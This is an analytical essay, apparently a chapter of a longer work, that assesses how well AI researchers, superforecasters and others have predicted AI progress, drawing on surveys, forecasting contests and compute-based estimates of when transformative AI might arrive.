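Denain and Ho respond to the complaint that others have already done the work they propose. They say most studies of AI's physical effects either forecast total economic output, which does not show when a particular technology will arrive, or rely on comparisons with fast-breeding animals. They are largely right. Even Binder's study does only part of what they ask for. It allows for "decades of engineering advances" and calculates how fast the finished system could spread. It does not estimate how long AI workers would need to develop a perovskite film that survives a year outdoors, or how that time would change if they thought a hundred times faster.

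Denain and Ho respond to the objection that the future is too uncertain for this kind of analysis with two successes they chose, Tsiolkovsky's rockets and Clarke's satellites. They add that the task is easier than ordinary forecasting because it is more about finding a plausible engineering path than a date. That defence fits exploratory engineering as Drexler defined it, but not their own third step, which is to estimate how long development would take. That time depends partly on how many designs will fail, and the success of Tsiolkovsky's equation is no evidence that anyone can predict that number well.

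Denain and Ho suggest studying a system weaker than a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. Their suggestion addresses the remaining objection, that nobody can model a superintelligence, just as a beginner at chess cannot predict a grandmaster's moves. If a billion AIs, each at least as good as the best human experts, could build molecular nanotechnology within a few years, a billion smarter ones surely could too, whatever their methods. The estimate for human-level AI is then a lower bound on what smarter systems can do.

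The logic is sound if the smarter AIs are as numerous and have the same laboratories and freedom to act. Their number may well differ, though. If each smarter AI needs a thousand times more computation, the computers that ran a billion experts can run only a million smarter AIs. The million might still do better, but that no longer follows from the argument. The bound also covers only what the AIs could do. People might forbid the project, or the AIs might pursue something else.

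A negative result is less informative, because smarter systems may succeed where human-level ones would fail. Denain and Ho accept this but say such a result would still help people find what they disagree about. Suppose, with invented numbers, that learning to build diamondoid parts takes 60 rounds of experiments, each lasting a month and depending on the one before. A billion experts can test many more reactions in each round, but they still need five years. A smarter system would finish sooner only if it needed fewer rounds or found a faster test. People who disagree about how soon nanotechnology would follow AGI could then argue about the number of rounds, starting by counting how many past projects in chemistry and materials science have needed.

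## How forecasts by researchers and others have fared

One hypothesis is that people who work every day within present limits expect new technology to arrive later than it does, because they judge the future by how hard things are with present tools. Their experience may also help them forecast, since people who have run experiments know how often an attempt fails and how long the next one takes. AI is a good field in which to test the hypothesis, because researchers have published dated forecasts since the 1950s and many of the dates have passed.

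### Yudkowsky's fire alarm

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that no event would make it socially acceptable to react to the prospect of AGI, because experts could explain away every sign of it until it existed. The title alludes to a 1968 experiment in which smoke filled a room where students were answering a questionnaire. Of the students who were alone, 75 per cent reacted, compared with only 10 per cent of those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke. Yudkowsky concluded that people hold back for fear of looking foolish, and that a fire alarm makes it acceptable to leave.

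Yudkowsky noticed that heads of AI laboratories gave three reasons for thinking AGI was decades away: they did not know how to build it with present technology, they found even current results very hard to get, and they saw every day how stupid their systems were. He replied that current difficulty is a poor guide to dates because tools improve so quickly. He guessed that in 2017 one graduate student could do in a week anything that all neural-network researchers together could have done about five years before. He added that the work never feels easier to people at the front of the field, because companies pay them to do what is still hard.

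Yudkowsky's historical examples mostly hold up, with some corrections. Wilbur Wright recalled in a 1908 speech that he had told his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years. The two of them flew in 1903. Wilbur had made the prediction after a disappointing season with a glider, which fits Yudkowsky's idea well.

Yudkowsky also writes that in 1939, three years before he ran the first reactor, the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction. The source is the physicist Leo Szilard, who recalled that Fermi called the possibility remote and, when pressed, put it at ten per cent. Despite his doubt, Fermi was doing experiments within months to find out.

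The third example is Ernest Rutherford, who called atomic power "moonshine" in a 1933 speech. He meant power from bombarding atoms with particles such as protons, most of which miss, and he was right about that method. Yudkowsky says Rutherford meant power from fission, but nobody discovered fission until the end of 1938. Szilard read a report of the speech in *The Times* and soon thought of a chain reaction carried by neutrons. He applied for a patent in 1934, before anyone knew of an element that could sustain such a reaction. Szilard had asked what a better method than bombardment would need, much as an exploratory engineer would.

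Three surprises chosen with hindsight cannot show how often experts are too pessimistic, and Yudkowsky grants that people also said "fifty years" when the true figure was fifty. He also offers a more direct observation from a conference, where he asked a panel of famous AI researchers to name the least impressive thing that they were very confident nobody could do within two years. After a silence, one named a robot that unloads a dishwasher without breaking anything. Another named a score of 80 or 90 per cent on Winograd schemas, short puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, on which the best programs then scored 50 to 60 per cent. Yudkowsky took their hesitation as a sign that they had no real model behind their confident talk of decades. The Winograd prediction was narrowly correct. The best score was only a little above 70 per cent in early 2019, but a program passed 90 later that year.

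A forecast can be reasonable even if the predicted date keeps receding. One reader of the essay imagined rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1. The expected wait is 20 rolls at the start, and it is still 20 rolls just before the 1 appears. If AGI depends on discoveries that come at random, an honest forecaster could say "twenty years" every year until it arrives. Yudkowsky's argument therefore supports giving a wide range of dates more than it supports giving an early one. He doubted that anyone could confidently forecast such timing more than a year or two ahead.

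### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has asked AI researchers nearly the same questions four times since 2016. In October 2023 it surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI journals and conferences (*2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023). It ran the latest round in December 2024 and released the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

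According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on that round, the team sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 answers, a response rate of 10 per cent. It kept 1,580 of the answers after removing those from people it had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less.

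The survey asks some participants when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when people could build machines to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply. Both questions concern feasibility, not adoption. The table gives the year by which the combined forecast reaches a 50 per cent chance.

| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
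|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | About 2137 | 76 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

These answers are hard to reconcile. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asks whether the researchers really expect people to have such machines and "effectively sit on that for several generations".

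Readers of Yudkowsky's essay suggested a less dramatic explanation. Participants who got the occupations question had to start by giving dates for four particular jobs, then name an occupation that machines would take over especially late and date that too. To be consistent, they would then tend to choose an even later date for full automation. Portfolio reports that the survey team does not know why the gap is so large. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining the answers to both questions and giving a range. For the 2023 survey, the result is a 20 per cent chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80 per cent chance by 2103.

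Forecasts also depend on definitions. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked four groups of experts when machines would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person (*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, 2016). The median date for an even chance of this was between 2040 and 2050. Researchers in 2024 gave a similar date for something much harder. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers about a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Of these, 22 per cent thought it already existed and another 24 per cent expected it within two years, according to Playtech's Romanian report on the poll, *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The sample is small, but the result suggests that the same researcher can hold both short and long timelines, depending on how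 the question defines AGI.

The changes between rounds fit the hypothesis better than the dates do. Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, noted that the tasks date had moved by only about two years since 2016. It then moved twelve years between August 2022 and October 2023, a period in which OpenAI released ChatGPT. Researchers had seen a better tool, though they had not discovered any new limit or law of nature. But a careful forecaster would also have changed the date after learning how well larger models worked.

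### A contest on exam scores

Nobody can yet score the surveys' main forecasts, but contests about test results produce answers quickly. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley whose group had created two popular tests of AI, paid for a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Professional forecasters predicted the best score that any AI system would have reached by 30 June of each of the next four years. Each question carried $5,000 in prizes. The tests included the multiple-choice exam MMLU and MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions. Steinhardt (2022), in *AI Forecasting One Year In*, gives the results for the first year:

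| Test | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | About 68% |
| Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Recognising images altered to fool the program | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

The MATH and MMLU results were far outside the ranges that the forecasters had thought likely. The best MATH score was 6.9 per cent when they made their forecasts. Google announced a score of 50.3 per cent on the last day that counted. Its researchers trained a very large language model on extra mathematical text, had it write out its reasoning, and took the most common of many answers. The paper that made step-by-step reasoning popular appeared in January 2022, after the forecasts were made.

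Percentage points exaggerate the surprise somewhat. Test scores often follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again near the top. Statisticians straighten such a curve by converting a score p into

x = ln(p/(1 − p))

On this scale, 6.9 per cent is −2.60, 12.7 per cent is −1.93 and 50.3 per cent is 0.01. The forecasters expected a rise of 0.67 in the first year, and the actual rise was 2.61, about four times as much. They also forecast 52 per cent for 2025, a rise of 2.68 over four years, or 0.67 a year, so they expected steady progress on this scale. Nearly all the rise they forecast for 2025 had happened by June 2022.

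Hypermind's website limited how wide a range forecasters could give, which explains part of the error. But Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good record that used software without this limit. Its forecast for the 2026 MATH score put 50.3 per cent at around the 75th percentile, so the group saw about a one-in-four chance that scores would be any higher four years later.

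Steinhardt thinks the median AI researcher would have done even worse than the Hypermind forecasters. He found their forecast of 52 per cent for 2025 surprisingly high when he first saw it, and he considers himself more optimistic about progress than most of his colleagues. At least one person had told his group that MATH was pointless because the problems were so far beyond what AI could do. This is the most direct evidence for the hypothesis, but it is weak because no group of researchers had recorded forecasts in advance.

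After one large surprise, he registered his own forecasts for June 2023, which he scored in *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023). The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th, so both were close to the middle.

### The 2022 tournament

The non-profit Forecasting Research Institute ran a broader comparison between June and October 2022. Its 169 participants were a mix of superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting events in general, and experts in subjects such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, they worked in teams, were offered money for accurate answers, and argued with one another in the hope of reaching agreement, but mostly did not reach it.

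By mid-2025 the institute could score 38 of the 172 questions. Four were about AI tests, including whether an AI system would by then have performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, the world's leading mathematics contest for school students. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI did so in July 2025. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the Forecasting Research Institute gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened:

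| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score reached | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score reached | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four outcomes were not independent, because better language models raised every score, so it is fairer to count them as one large surprise than as four. If they had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would have implied about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four, and the experts' about 1 in 500.

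The same people expected too much of green technology, so they did not underestimate technology in general. The median superforecaster thought that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert thought $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median forecasts were 0.32 million among superforecasters and 0.60 million among experts.

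The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, and that both did much better than educated members of the public. But individual participants were no more accurate than a simple rule that assumes nothing will change, or one that extends the present trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but not enough to beat the trend rule. Accuracy on these questions was also unrelated to participants' views of long-term risks, so the results don't show whose long-term forecasts to believe.

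### The 2026 panel

The institute now surveys a standing panel of experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public. In a round that began on 20 April 2026, it asked about METR's time horizons, the length of task that an AI system can complete with a given reliability. At 80 per cent reliability, the best figure for software tasks was then 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives these medians:

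| Group | Longest horizon by the end of 2026 | First system to reach 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months implies a doubling about every seven months. That was METR's long-run average for the horizon at 50 per cent reliability, but progress has since been faster. In May 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that the 80 per cent horizon had recently been doubling every 4.2 months. At that rate, it would reach about 6 hours by the end of the year.

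Even at the slower rate, the horizon would pass eight hours in the autumn of 2027, but the median expert forecast was 2030. The experts apparently expected progress to slow sharply, or allowed for that possibility. They may be right, since many trends do slow, but the forecasters in the 2022 tournament had done no better than a simple extrapolation of past progress.

### Whether daily work is to blame

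The evidence is mixed on whether working with present tools makes people too pessimistic. If it does, those who work with them most should give the latest dates. Steinhardt, who trains models, expected less progress than the Hypermind forecasters, most of whom presumably do not train models. But in the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave the AI results lower probabilities than AI experts did. Superforecasters do not train neural networks, so laboratory habits cannot explain their error directly. They might have picked up their pessimism from what researchers wrote, but then the researchers should have been at least as pessimistic.

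The heads of AI companies have given the earliest dates. Wladawsky-Berger (2025), a technology writer, reported from early results of the institute's panel that industry leaders expected human-level AI between 2026 and 2029, well before the median expert did. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 per cent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without help. These people have a commercial interest in sounding confident. They also see unreleased models and know how many chips they have ordered, so they may be thinking about next year's limits rather than the current ones that an academic with a few GPUs has in mind.

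Caution about trends probably explains more. Forecasters know that most steep trends flatten, so they guess below the trend line. Both the 2026 panel and the MATH forecasters did this, though Steinhardt found even the MATH forecast of 52 per cent for 2025 bold. Such caution is generally sensible, but when one cause, such as larger language models, keeps all the trends rising, it makes the forecasts too low on every question.

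Forecasting contests built around famous tests may exaggerate how far people underestimate AI as a whole. Researchers create a test because present systems fail it, so scores have plenty of room to rise, and if the test becomes popular, many teams try to raise them. One of Steinhardt's readers mentioned an older language test on which the best score went from 7.3 to 49 per cent within a year. A forecaster who had looked at how earlier tests fared would have been less surprised by MATH. On Steinhardt's least popular test, which used altered images, progress was slower than forecast.

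Wording can also create an apparent bias, as the gap between tasks and occupations shows. A similar problem arose when the institute asked its panel of experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario. The average answer was 23 per cent. The institute first reported this as a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress, and Wladawsky-Berger repeated that claim. But an expert who was sure that progress would be moderate could still expect 23 per cent of the panel to call it rapid. The institute corrected its report after critics pointed this out, as readers noted under its post *Introducing LEAP*.

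Researchers have also predicted advances too early, sometimes by decades. In 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had written one of the first AI programs, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years; it took forty. In 1965 Simon wrote that machines would be able to do any work a man could do within twenty years. Marvin Minsky, later Drexler's thesis adviser, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be largely solved within a generation. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of AlexNet's designers, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would obviously do better within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. Hospitals still employ radiologists and need more of them.

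People seem to extrapolate from their own recent experience, whether it was easy or hard, more than from the power of their tools. Wilbur Wright was pessimistic after a bad summer with a glider. Simon and Minsky were optimistic even though their computers were far weaker than a modern telephone. Their field was new and their first programs had succeeded quickly, and Simon had just seen one prove theorems.

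People who deliberately think past present limits can also predict advances too early. In April 2025 Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI systems outperform the best human programmers by March 2027. When the group graded the scenario's predictions for 2025, it found that measurable progress had run at about two-thirds of the predicted speed. At that rate, the superhuman programmer would arrive nearly 35 months after publication instead of 23, in early 2028. The scenario was faster than the group's own median forecasts, so the slower progress reflects less badly on its forecasting than it might seem to, and an error of a year would be much smaller than Simon's.

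The hypothesis is therefore partly right, but daily work with present tools is only one of several causes, and probably not the largest. A randomised survey could test the hypothesis properly. Half the researchers would forecast next year's scores in the usual way, and the other half would first write down what they would build with a hundred times as much compute. If the second group's forecasts were higher and closer to the results, the habit of thinking within present budgets would be a source of error.

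### From a design to a date

People who follow a field closely can forecast about a year ahead quite well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares median forecasts for several AI tests with the results. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, the forecast was 40 per cent and the result 40.7. On OSWorld, which tests simple computer use, the forecast was 60 per cent and the result 72.6. The one big miss was on Cybench, a set of computer-security exercises, where forecasters expected 62 per cent and the best system reached 82.

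Overall progress is easier to forecast than any one ability. For example, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how models suddenly became much better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. Researchers disagree about how predictable such jumps are. Practitioners more reliably forecast obstacles they have already met, such as the time it takes to build a data centre or the failure rate of large training runs.

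An exploratory design can supply the amount of some resource that would be enough, but it has no date in it. A trend in the resource does have dates, but nothing in the trend indicates how much is enough. Together they give a forecast. If C is the compute that developers can use now, R the compute a design requires, and g the factor by which C grows each year, then the wait in years is

t = log(R/C)/log g

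For C, the largest run with a published estimate was worth about 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2025, measured by the methods of 2020. Kokotajlo thought that 10³⁵ FLOP would very probably be enough for transformative AI with those methods. A much more hopeful figure is 10³², Cotra's median for a network as powerful as a brain that learns from quick feedback. If effective compute grows at the measured 10.7-fold a year, or at the 3.6-fold that Cotra expected, developers will have enough in these years, counting from the middle of 2025:

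| Compute required | Growth of 10.7-fold a year | Growth of 3.6-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10³² FLOP | 2028 | 2030 |
| 10³⁵ FLOP | 2031 | 2036 |

For the larger requirement at the slower rate, for example, the calculation is

log₁₀(10³⁵/(1.2 × 10²⁹))/log₁₀ 3.6 = 5.92/0.556 ≈ 10.6 years.

A practitioner would ask how much this would cost. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, the faster rate still needs about 3.6 times as much actual computation every year, or roughly 1,500 times as much in 2031 as in 2025. Even if the price of compute halves every two and a half years, the 2031 equivalent of a run that cost $1 billion in 2025 would cost about $300 billion. Developers may not be able to pay for that, so 2031 is an optimistic date for the larger requirement.

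Someone who has built data centres might add another year or two for power supplies, late chips and failed runs, which gives a range of about 2029 to 2038. This range depends on Kokotajlo's judgement that 10³⁵ FLOP is enough. He gave that a probability of 80 per cent, which leaves a one-in-five chance that more is needed, and the date could then be much later. It could also be earlier if somebody finds a design that needs less compute. Developers will learn which growth rate is right by measuring it each year, but they can narrow the range for the compute required only by analysing better designs or building a system that works.
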